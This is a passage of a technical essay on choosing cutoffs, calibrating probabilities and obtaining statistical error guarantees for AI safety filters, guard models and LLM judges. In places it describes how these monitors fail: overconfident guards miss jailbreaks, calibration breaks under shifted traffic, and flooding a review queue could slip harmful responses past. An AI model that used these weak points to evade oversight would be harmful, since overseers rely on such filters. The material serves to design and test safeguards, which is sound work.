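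Yun and colleagues also put prices on the errors, so we can check their cutoffs. A false positive costs $30,000 in unnecessary drugs, a missed case costs $8,000 in lost health, and a scan costs $4,000. A missed case therefore costs only 0.27 times as much as a false positive, and without scans a doctor should treat only if the probability of amyloid is above 79%. Yet they chose the single cutoff by Youden's index. Because 52.4% of the participants had amyloid, this weights a missed case at 0.91 times a false positive, more than three times the ratio their prices give.

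The prices also determine where the middle zone should be. If the scan is always right, it's worth paying for when the expected cost of deciding without it is more than $4,000. For a patient the doctor would otherwise leave untreated, that means p × 8,000 > 4,000, or p above 50%. For one the doctor would otherwise treat, it means (1 − p) × 30,000 > 4,000, or p below 87%. Cutoffs set at 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity don't depend on these prices, and they can differ widely between groups of patients. *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay* used that rule in two groups at a Chinese memory clinic. The cutoffs were 1.54 and 3.94 in one group, with 26.5% of patients in the middle zone, and 2.77 and 4.66 in the other, with 17.1%.

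### A band for human review

A safety filter can use two cutoffs, allowing responses that score below the lower one, blocking those that score above the upper one, and sending the rest to human reviewers. The number of reviewers usually limits how many responses they can check, so the operator has to set the cutoffs to make the best use of their time.

The value of reviewing a response is the expected cost of the mistake the review might prevent. That cost is p × k if the system would otherwise let the response through, and 1 − p if it would block it. Reviews are most valuable at the single cutoff, where the two costs are equal, and less valuable further from it in either direction. The operator should therefore start at the single cutoff and widen the band in both directions, always adding the remaining responses most worth reviewing, until the reviewers have no time left.

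The table shows the best bands for the running example at k = 20, for different numbers of reviews per 10,000 responses. The first cost column assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. The last cost column assumes that they misjudge 21% of responses, as the Safe RLHF annotators did if their disagreements were random. Neither column includes the reviewers' wages.

| Reviews | Band | Missed by the filter | Wrongly blocked by the filter | Cost with perfect reviewers | Cost with 21% reviewer errors |
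|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (cutoff 1.448) | 58 | 723 | 1,883 | 1,883 |
| 500 | 1.42 to 1.87 | 56 | 301 | 1,421 | 1,658 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 to 2.52 | 48 | 58 | 1,018 | 1,589 |
| 2,000 | 0.88 to 3.33 | 26 | 4 | 524 | 1,573 |

The band extends much further above the single cutoff than below it. At a score of 1.87, the chance of harm is only about 10%, so about nine out of ten blocks there are mistakes that a reviewer could prevent. The first 500 reviews therefore prevent more than 400 mistaken blocks but catch hardly any additional harmful responses.

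If reviewers were perfect, the cost would keep falling as they reviewed more responses. With realistic error rates, the first 1,000 reviews bring nearly all of the reduction. The next 1,000 lower the cost almost no further, because the reviewers' mistakes add about as much cost as their corrections remove. An operator in that position would do better to have two or three people judge each of the most uncertain responses than to widen the band.

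The system also needs a rule for when the queue is full. Hazan and colleagues discuss the same problem for patients with intermediate blood results and no access to a scan. Their options include giving the drugs only to patients with clearly high results and repeating the blood test later. A filter usually can't wait, but it can apply the single cutoff of 1.448 to scores within the band. If it instead let every unreviewed response through, someone could flood the queue with borderline requests to get a harmful one past it.

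### Harms too severe to price

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can give a number for the worst harms. It may be reasonable to count a missed insult as being as bad as five wrongful blocks, but few people would claim to know how many wrongful blocks equal one usable recipe for a nerve agent. Medicine has had similar difficulty setting thresholds. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, which covers a disease that is often fatal without treatment, finds no consensus on how to determine the treatment threshold, despite several attempts. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors haven't used the threshold model widely because its results often seemed implausibly far from the thresholds seen in practice.

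The usual reply, which Smits makes, is that any cutoff in use is the best one for some ratio of costs, even if the operator refuses to name that ratio. This holds as long as a higher score always means a higher chance of harm. In the running example, an operator who won't say how bad it is to miss a nerve-agent response, and settles for a 1% false-positive rate, has acted as if missing a harmful response were only 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful block. Almost nobody would defend that ratio for a nerve agent, so calculating it is useful even to someone who can't say what the right ratio is. Vickers and colleagues add in their guide to decision curves that if nobody can tell whether a 40% risk is high or low, the prediction can't be used to make a decision.

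This reply is correct, but it helps less with rare harms than with common ones. The implied ratio depends on prevalence, and an operator may have little idea how rare the worst requests are. If harmful responses made up one in a million instead of 2%, the same cutoff of 2.326 would imply a ratio of about 70,000. If an operator knows the prevalence only to within a factor of 100, the implied ratio is at least that uncertain.

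Very high ratios also produce thresholds that nobody can apply. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block whenever the chance of harm is above one in a million. That rule might well recommend blocking every question about chemistry. No threshold-setting sample is large enough to show which scores correspond to such a chance, so the calculation mostly reflects guesses about the far end of the distribution, where the operator has few or no examples.

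It helps to give severe harms their own scorer and cutoff instead of averaging them with insults into a single cost ratio k. Dangerous requests are less rare among chemistry questions than in overall traffic, and an operator can collect or write realistic examples of them. The operator could then set a maximum share of those examples that the filter may miss, without stating a cost ratio. The limit still implies one, so whoever approves it should see how many harmless chemistry questions the filter would block for each dangerous one it stopped.

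## Turning scores into probabilities

The cutoff from the cost-based rule is a probability. If missing a harmful response is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block any response whose probability of harm is above 4.8%. To apply this cutoff to raw scores, an operator needs a function that converts scores into probabilities of harm, fitted on labelled responses from outside the scorer's training data.

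In the running example, the function that converts scores to probabilities is known, because both bell curves and the 2% prevalence are known. The log-odds of harm at score z are 2z − 2 − ln 49, so the chance of harm is σ(2z − 5.89). That chance is 2% at a score of 1.0, 4.8% at 1.448 and 53% at 3.0. With real scores, the operator has to estimate the function from data.

### Three functions to fit

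Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, assumes that the function has the same form as in the example:

q = σ(a·z + b).

The software chooses a and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With enough data from the running example, it would find a = 2 and b = −5.89. With little data, the curve can become too steep, so Platt's method replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) gives these targets as (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for harmful items and 1/(N₋ + 2) for harmless ones, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of harmful and harmless items. With 20 harmful items, the target for harmful items is 0.955.

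Platt scaling fits a sigmoid curve, so it fails when the true curve has a different shape. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested it on ten kinds of classifier. It worked well where the scores bunched in the middle of the range, but poorly for naive Bayes, which pushes scores towards the extremes. It also made the calibration of some already well-calibrated classifiers slightly worse, because the curve fitted badly at both ends. The poor fit at the low end matters for safety filters, whose cutoffs may be set at only a few per cent chance of harm. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, construct a case in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated however large the sample.

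Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift b. It divides the score by one fitted number, T:

q = σ(z/T).

For a guard model, z is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". If z is 4, the model's own probability of "unsafe" is 98%, and dividing z by a temperature of 4 lowers that to 73%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized this method, called temperature scaling, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that recent networks were much too confident, whereas Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found the small networks of 2005 well calibrated. One likely reason is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. For one image classifier, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

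But temperature scaling always maps a score of zero to 50%. In the running example, the true chance of harm at zero is 0.3%, so temperature scaling can't produce the right curve. It corrects confidence that is too strong or too weak in both directions, but not a general lean towards "safe" or "unsafe". *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found this with combined verdicts from several LLM judges, and recommends Platt scaling as the fallback when labels are scarce.

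Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. It fits a staircase that minimises the squared difference between its steps and the labels. The usual algorithm sorts the items by score, starts with each label as its own estimate, and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. The five responses used earlier to illustrate AUROC show how it works:

| Response | Score | Label | Isotonic estimate |
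|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0 (harmless) | 0% |
| B | 0.2 | 0 (harmless) | 0% |
| C | 0.8 | 1 (harmful) | 50% |
| D | 1.3 | 0 (harmless) | 50% |
| E | 2.5 | 1 (harmful) | 100% |

C and D are in the wrong order, so the algorithm assigns their average to both. The top step has a probability of 1 on the basis of a single response, which shows how badly the method can overfit. The steps also merge different scores, so no cutoff on the new scale can separate C from D, although a cutoff on the old scale could.

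Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the labelled sample from 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling did better on samples smaller than about 200 to 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression did at least as well from 1,000 upwards. That threshold is probably too low for safety scores. In their eight problems, between 3% and 53% of cases were positive. At 2% prevalence, 1,000 random responses would include only about 20 harmful ones, and the upper steps of the isotonic fit would depend on those 20.

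Scores with few distinct values cause further trouble. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that isotonic regression memorised the data when given such scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to match the grades of three LLM judges to 300 grades from an expert panel. The judges were stricter than the experts, so the method raised their grades. Since the maximum was still 5, the grades were squeezed near the top of the scale.

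### Measuring the remaining error

After fitting a conversion, an operator should check it on fresh labelled responses. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts items into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed share, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |observed share − average prediction|.

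Suppose an operator considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, and therefore blocks at 20%. A check on 10,000 responses gives these results:

| Predicted chance of harm | Responses | Average prediction | Harmful | Observed share | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 9,500 | 0.5% | 57 | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 20% to 40% | 300 | 30% | 15 | 5% | 25 | 0.750 |
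| 40% or more | 200 | 65% | 128 | 64% | 1 | 0.020 |
| All | 10,000 | | 200 | | | 0.865 |

Just above the cutoff, the predictions are six times too high, even though the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.9 points. In the middle bin, the system blocks 285 harmless responses to stop 15 harmful ones. That is 19 harmless responses blocked for each harmful one, when the operator was willing to accept only four. The ECE is still low because it averages over all responses, and 95% of them are far from the cutoff and easy to classify.

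Rossellini and colleagues show that, in general, an average error of δ over all responses allows an error of up to δ divided by the share of responses in the range that matters. Here that is 0.865/0.03, or 29 points. They propose a different measure, cutoff calibration error, which is the largest difference between the predicted and actual number of harmful items in any range of predicted probabilities, as a share of all items. This is easier to estimate than exact ECE, which depends on the true chance of harm at every score. It also limits how much an operator loses by treating the probabilities as correct. But their bound still has to be divided by the share of items in a range, so it can't rule out a serious error in a range with few items.

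The choice of bins can also hide errors. *ProbGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model trained to estimate risk, uses ten equal-width bins. In the running example, 96% of responses would fall in the first bin, from 0% to 10%. The 4.8% cutoff lies inside that bin, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

Many studies, including Guo and colleagues', compare a model's confidence in its verdict with how often that verdict is correct. A predicted 3% chance of harm then counts as 97% confidence in "safe". This comparison is reasonable for a cutoff of 50%, but it is little help in judging a cutoff of 5%.

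A low ECE doesn't show that the scores are informative. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) describes a spam filter that assigns every email a 10% chance of being spam. If 10% of emails are spam, the filter is perfectly calibrated but useless. Similarly, if 2% of responses are harmful, a scorer that gives every response a 0% chance of harm has an ECE of only 2 percentage points but never blocks anything.

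The most useful check is therefore to label responses with predictions near the cutoff. If an operator labels 400 responses with predictions around 5%, about 20 should be harmful, and the observed share will have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal an error like the one in the table.

### The first broad audit of guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of this kind in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, posted in October 2024. They tested 9 guard models on 12 public datasets, using the probabilities of the verdict tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

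Even the lowest average ECEs were poor, at 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). The Llama Guard models averaged between 16% and 29% on prompts. Most of the errors came from overconfidence. Several models gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%, and they often labeled harmful text safe with high confidence. On one set of prompts, the original Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful ones but flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

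On prompts containing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training, WildGuard had a high F1 score (92.8%) but also a high ECE (34.9%). F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate, and a score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. If both figures describe the same verdicts, wrong verdicts can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE, and the other 21 or more must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. Overconfidence therefore can't explain the high ECE, and a cutoff well above 50% would have missed many jailbreaks that the model caught at 50%.

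Calibration also depended on which model wrote the responses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on Qwen's responses and 39.4% on Zephyr's. These subsets had only 62 and 33 responses, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples, so the exact figures aren't reliable. Still, the pattern fits the guards' training data. Liu and colleagues point out that Llama Guard was trained on responses from Meta's own models, while WildGuard and two other guards were trained on a more varied set.

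### What recalibration recovered

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities without retraining the models. They fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, the set of alarming-sounding prompts, and applied it to every other dataset. WildGuard's average ECE fell slightly, from 14.4% to 14.0% on prompts and from 18.8% to 18.3% on responses, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

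They also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one verdict as bias. It then divides the probability of each verdict by its probability for the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1. The original Llama Guard rated a space as 75.5% likely to be safe, so a prompt that it rates at 50% unsafe becomes 75.5% unsafe. In log-odds, this adds the same constant to every score. That corrects an overall bias toward one verdict, which temperature scaling can't do, but it doesn't correct overconfidence as temperature scaling can.

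Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. It raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%, because that model rates a single space as 99.5% safe and the correction therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. On responses, the method made seven of nine guards worse. Even the gains on prompts leave the probabilities far from usable, although Liu and colleagues call the method "impressively effective" there.

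Labels from the right material helped more. With 100 labelled examples from the same collection as the test data, a new temperature gave these results:

| Guard and task | Original ECE | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
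| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

An operator with only 100 labelled responses from live traffic should therefore use those instead of a much larger public dataset. The errors in the last column are still large, perhaps because temperature scaling can't remove a bias towards "safe".

### Guard models and judges in 2026

Newer guards are somewhat better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) reports an ECE of 8.75% for its guard model, LLaDA-Guard, and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares four guards with six general-purpose LLMs on about 1,200 items, half of them harmful, from six benchmarks. The guards' average ECEs were 7.6% for Aegis, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. The training data for Aegis and WildGuard overlaps with some of the benchmarks,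 which probably lowered their ECEs.

Temperature scaling worked much better for Hu. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the calibration error of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Gemma-2-9B, ECE fell from 16.9% to 3.7%. Hu's results probably differ from the earlier audit's mainly because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test data were similar. Liu and colleagues also capped the temperature at 5, while five of Hu's six models needed higher values, between 5.7 and 8.1 for four of them and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

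Llama-3.1-8B's average calibration error also hid a large difference between harmful and harmless items. The model flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, which gave 37% on the balanced set. If 2% of the items had been harmful, the overall ECE would have been about 72%. Calibration error measured on a balanced benchmark can therefore be far from the error on live traffic, even if the model and the types of text are the same.

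For LLM judges, the main lesson from recent work is to calibrate the probability of the event that the system will act on. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with ratings from workers. Isotonic regression removed almost all of the average bias in the scores, but when the researchers applied a cutoff to the corrected scores, the resulting share of acceptable responses was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Directly fitting the probability that a worker would accept a response reduced the error in the overall share to at most 0.1 points. A constant that ignored the judge did about as well, so that figure doesn't show that the judges' scores were informative. An operator who wants to block responses rated 4 or higher for harm should likewise fit the probability of such a rating, which isn't equivalent to predicting the average rating and then cutting at 4.

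### Correcting for a different prevalence

Labelled datasets usually contain a much larger share of harmful items than live traffic does. If that is the only difference, an operator can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule. The odds of harm at a score are its likelihood ratio times the prior odds, prevalence / (1 − prevalence). The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how many harmful and harmless items there are, so it is the same for the labelled data and the live traffic. Therefore:

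new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

Suppose half of the labelled data was harmful and a given score corresponded to a 50% probability of harm. The old odds and the old prior odds are then both 1. At a prevalence of 2%, the new prior odds are 2/98, or 1/49, so the same score now corresponds to a 2% probability of harm. The table applies the correction to other values.

| Probability when half the data is harmful | At 2% prevalence | At 0.2% prevalence |
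|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 1.8% |
| 98% | 50.0% | 8.9% |
| 99.5% | 80.2% | 28.5% |

In traffic with 2% prevalence, a cost-based cutoff of 4.8% corresponds to a cutoff of 71% on a guard model calibrated on balanced data. An operator who entered 4.8% into that model would block far too much, and one who used 50% because it looked neutral would block content with as little as a 2% chance of harm.

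Correcting for prevalence adds a constant to the log-odds. LLaDA-Guard's score s is the log-probability of the text under the label "unsafe" minus its log-probability under "safe", which estimates the log-likelihood ratio. Lek and colleagues convert s to a probability with σ(s), which assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common. At 2% prevalence, the formula becomes σ(s − 3.89). Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it only rescales the score. A single fitted temperature, which Hu suggests is enough to give calibrated cutoffs, therefore works only for traffic with about the same prevalence as the data used to fit it.

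The correction also reduces the labelling needed. An operator can fit Platt scaling to 200 harmful and 200 harmless responses and then shift b. In the running example, balanced data gives b = −2, and subtracting 3.89 gives the −5.89 found earlier. The operator still has to estimate prevalence from a random sample of traffic. If 20 of 1,000 random responses are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, so a corrected probability of 4.8% could be anywhere from 2.7% to 6.8%.

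Another way to estimate a new prevalence uses unlabelled traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists this method under the names of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. The method starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects every probability for it, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. This saves labelling, but any miscalibration in the original probabilities carries over into the estimate.

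All these corrections assume that the proportion of harmful items may change between the labelled data and the new traffic, but that the distributions of scores for harmful and harmless items each stay the same. This is doubtful in practice, because benchmarks often contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while most real prompts are plainly innocent. Suppose the harmless responses in live traffic have an average score of −1 instead of 0. At a score of 1.0, the likelihood ratio is then 4.5 instead of 1, and the true chance of harm at 2% prevalence is 8.4%. The correction would give 2%, which is below a cutoff of 4.8%, so the system would let through responses that it should block.

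### What a calibrated probability leaves open

Calibration lets an operator state a cost-based cutoff as a probability of harm. A cutoff of 4.8% means the same thing for a cost model, a guard model and an activation probe if each is well calibrated, while a raw-score cutoff of 1.448 applies to only one scorer. Calibration doesn't make the scorer better at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. Platt and temperature scaling keep the scores in the same order (as long as the Platt slope a is positive), so they offer no new operating points.

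The probability is only the chance that the annotators, under their rule, would label a response harmful. The same response could have a well-calibrated probability of 5% under one rule and 40% under a stricter one. Some measured miscalibration is disagreement about what counts as harmful. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's test, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm, while the benchmarks count many more. Fitting a new curve to the benchmark labels would change what ShieldGemma's number refers to but wouldn't teach the model to recognise the other types.

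The probability still doesn't measure severity. An operator can fit a separate conversion for each type of harm, but this needs enough labelled examples of every type, and the most severe types are usually the rarest.

Finally, a conversion fitted on one kind of material may be wrong for another. Guo and colleagues state that the data used for fitting and the data met later must come from the same distribution. Jailbreaks and responses from a new model violate this assumption. The conversion can also be wrong for parts of ordinary traffic, because calibration over the whole sample doesn't guarantee calibration within each part. Suppose that, of 1,000 responses with a predicted 5% chance of harm, 500 are about chemistry and 500 are jokes. If 45 of the chemistry responses and 5 of the jokes are harmful, the prediction is right overall, but the true chances are 9% for chemistry and 1% for jokes.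 A cutoff of 6% would then pass all 1,000 responses, including the chemistry responses it was meant to block.

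## Setting a cutoff to a guaranteed error rate

Operators can set a cutoff without estimating the probability of harm. They choose a limit on one error rate, such as a false-positive rate of 1%, and use a labelled sample to find a cutoff that meets it. This is useful because a probability is only as reliable as the function that produced it, and few operators have enough labels near the cutoff to check that function. The scorer only has to rank items, so the same methods work for a cost model's unbounded scores and a guard model's token probabilities.

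### Why the plain quantile isn't enough

The simplest method is to sort the scores of 1,000 harmless items and put the cutoff just above the 990th. Ten items score higher, so the false-positive rate in the sample is 1%. The rate on new traffic depends on which 1,000 items were sampled. It exceeds 1% for 58% of samples and is between 0.6% and 1.7% for 90% of them.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) used the same two bell curves as the running example to demonstrate the problem. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items, about half of them harmless, and for each dataset found the lowest cutoff that kept the measured false-positive rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these cutoffs had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation did no better, because it also leaves no margin for error in the estimate.

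### The Neyman–Pearson rule

Neyman–Pearson classification, which takes its name from a principle in statistical testing, puts a limit on one error rate and then makes the other as low as possible. Tong and colleagues turned it into a rule that works with any scorer. The operator chooses a limit α on the false-positive rate and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it, then sorts the scores of n harmless items that played no part in training. If the cutoff is just above the k-th lowest score, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is at most

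v(k) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. To see why, imagine the score that exactly a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. The cutoff is too low only if at least k of the n sampled items fall below that score, and v(k) is the probability of this. The operator uses the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ.

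The strictest option is to put the cutoff above every harmless item in the sample. Then v(n) = (1 − α)^n, which has to be at most δ, so the sample needs at least

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

items. For a 1% limit with 95% confidence, this gives 299. With 298, the chance of failure is still 5.004%.

A larger sample allows a less cautious cutoff. The table applies the rule to the running example, with a 1% limit and 95% confidence. The last three columns give median results over many samples.

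| Harmless items in the sample | Number allowed above the cutoff | True false-positive rate | Cutoff | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.23% | 2.83 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.47% | 2.60 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 2.39 | 35% |
| Exact distribution known | | 1% | 2.33 | 37% |

The guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and it holds however poor the model is, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out about risk control in general. A scorer that returned random numbers would meet the 1% limit but catch only about 1% of harmful responses. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that the minimum sample size applies only to the items used to set the cutoff. The amount of training data affects how many harmful items the scorer catches, but not the guarantee.

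*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) applied the rule to eight detectors of images subtly altered to fool a classifier. It used 50,000 normal images to set cutoffs that would limit each detector's false-positive rate to 0.1% with 95% confidence. All eight stayed within the limit on 100,000 new normal images from the same source, with false-positive rates from 0.027% to 0.099%. However, for one type of attack, the detection rate ranged from 14% for the worst detector to 99.97% for the best.

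### A guarantee on average

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer labels. It limits the error rate averaged over all the samples an operator might have drawn. Each item has a loss L that depends on the cutoff c and is never more than B. The method picks the most permissive cutoff for which

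(L₁(c) + … + Lₙ(c) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

To limit the miss rate to α, the operator takes a sample of n harmful items and assigns a loss of 1 to each miss, meaning an item that scores below the cutoff. The condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the sample may contain at most 49 misses, because 50/1,001 is just under 5% and 51/1,001 is over it.

The added 1 stands for the next harmful item, whose score is still unseen. If that item comes from the same source as the sample, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The system misses the item only if it ranks among the lowest 50, which has a probability of 4.995%. This argument requires the items to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

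The 5% is an average over samples, so a cutoff set from a single sample can have a higher miss rate. For a cutoff with 49 misses among 1,000 items, the true miss rate exceeds 5% about 48% of the time and lies between 3.9% and 6.2% about 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured a similar spread in a program that outlines polyps in gut images. They used 1,000 images to set its cutoff to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels, repeating this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate on the remaining images averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In a second task with 4,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.52 points.

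The loss can also take values between 0 and 1. An operator could count a missed insult as 0.1 and a missed bomb recipe as 1, and limit the average. The cutoff would then account for severity, but many harmless passes or minor misses could offset a few serious misses, as in the average cost limits of Safe RLHF.

The method also requires that a stricter cutoff never increases any item's loss. Miss rates meet this condition, but precision doesn't, because raising the cutoff can raise or lower the share of flags that are correct. For losses that break the condition, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which the average loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the operator set. Two later papers give weaker guarantees for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the requirement with a condition on how much the chosen setting changes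 when one item is removed from the sample. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that, for a fixed list of m cutoffs and a sample of n items, the loss can exceed the limit by an amount of order √(ln m / n). For 100 cutoffs and 1,000 items, that expression is 0.068, which is larger than a 5% limit.

### Testing a list of settings

Some systems have more than one number to set, such as separate cutoffs for hate and violence or the two ends of a band for human review. *Learn then Test* (2021) handles these by treating each combination as a hypothesis to test:

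1. List the candidate settings before looking at the sample.
2. For each one, calculate how likely the sample would be to contain so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit α.
3. Approve the settings for which this probability is small enough, after a correction for the number of tests.
4. Choose any approved setting, for example the one that blocks the fewest harmless items.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved setting meets the limit, so the operator can pick the best one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates and 95% confidence, each must pass a test at 0.5% instead of 5%. If the candidates have a natural order, the operator can instead start with the safest, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. This needs no further correction, because an unsafe setting can be approved only if the first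 unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

The table compares the methods for 1,000 harmful items and a 5% limit on the miss rate.

| Method | Misses allowed in the sample | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 50 | 54% |
| Conformal risk control | 49 | 48% |
| Neyman–Pearson rule, 95% confidence | 38 | 4% |
| Learn then Test, ten candidates with Bonferroni's correction | 32 | at most 5% for all ten together |

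Conformal risk control therefore gives nearly the same cutoff as the plain quantile for a sample of this size. Its guarantee suits someone who sets many cutoffs and cares about their average performance. An operator who will use one cutoff for a year has more reason to want confidence in that particular cutoff, and should accept the wider margin this requires.

### Rare and severe harms

For severe harms, the operator usually wants to limit the miss rate, but harmful examples are scarce. The table gives the smallest sample that can support each limit, assuming the cutoff is low enough to catch every harmful item in that sample.

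| Limit on the miss rate | With 95% confidence | On average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

If 2% of responses are harmful, finding 59 harmful ones takes about 2,950 random responses. If one response in a million helps with a nerve agent, finding 59 of those takes about 59 million. For harms this rare, operators have to write examples or collect them from attempts to break the system. The guarantee then applies to requests like those examples, which may not resemble the requests of someone who actually wants a nerve agent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request also carry much less information than 59 independent requests.

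With only 20 examples, the lowest miss rate that the Neyman–Pearson rule can guarantee with 95% confidence is 13.9%. Even that requires a cutoff low enough to catch all 20. In the running example, such a cutoff would typically flag about 43% of harmless responses.

A single labelling mistake can determine a cutoff of this kind. If a harmless response scores 0 and an annotator labels it harmful, the cutoff has to drop to 0 to catch it, and the system then blocks half of all harmless responses. Someone should reread the lowest-scoring examples labelled harmful before setting the cutoff.

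Tong and colleagues had a similarly small sample in data from a project that tries to predict state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded the start of a mass killing, and half of those went into training, which left 30 for setting the cutoff. With so few cases, no cutoff can guarantee a miss rate below 7.4% with 90% confidence. For the best of three models, they suggest that a 20% limit on the miss rate is reasonable if political scientists want false alarms on no more than 40% of the other records. A model with these error rates is useful for deciding where to look more closely, but a safety filter with the same rates would be hard to accept as the only protection against a catastrophic harm.

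### Scores with only ten values

All these methods choose a cutoff from the distinct scores that the scorer returns, and an LLM judge may return very few. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. Across all 39,935 emails, Claude returned 11 different values and GPT-4o returned 10. BERT, a smaller model that they trained for the task, returned 1,176.

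The cutoffs are set for a false-positive rate of 1% using 2,000 legitimate emails. For each new email, the software counts how many of the 2,000 have an equal or higher score, adds 1 and divides by 2,001. It acts if the result is at most 1%, which means that at most 19 of the 2,000 score as high or higher. This is conformal risk control applied to false positives. For 95% confidence, the Neyman–Pearson rule would allow only 12 instead of 19. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary cutoff chosen on a separate validation set.

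| Scorer | False positives, ordinary cutoff | False positives, conformal cutoff | Harmful emails caught, ordinary cutoff | Harmful emails caught, conformal cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Ordinary spam made up 71% of the "harmful" emails. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression did not change the results for Claude and GPT-4o, because neither method can separate emails that share a score.

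The fall from 4.0% to 0.8% for Claude seems too large for the guarantee alone to explain. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to measure a 1% rate with a standard error of about 0.24 points, so sampling error can't explain an overshoot of 3 points. Tied scores are a more likely cause. If many legitimate emails share the score at the chosen percentile, a cutoff at that score flags all of them. The conformal formula counts ties against the cutoff, but so does a direct count of the validation emails it flags.

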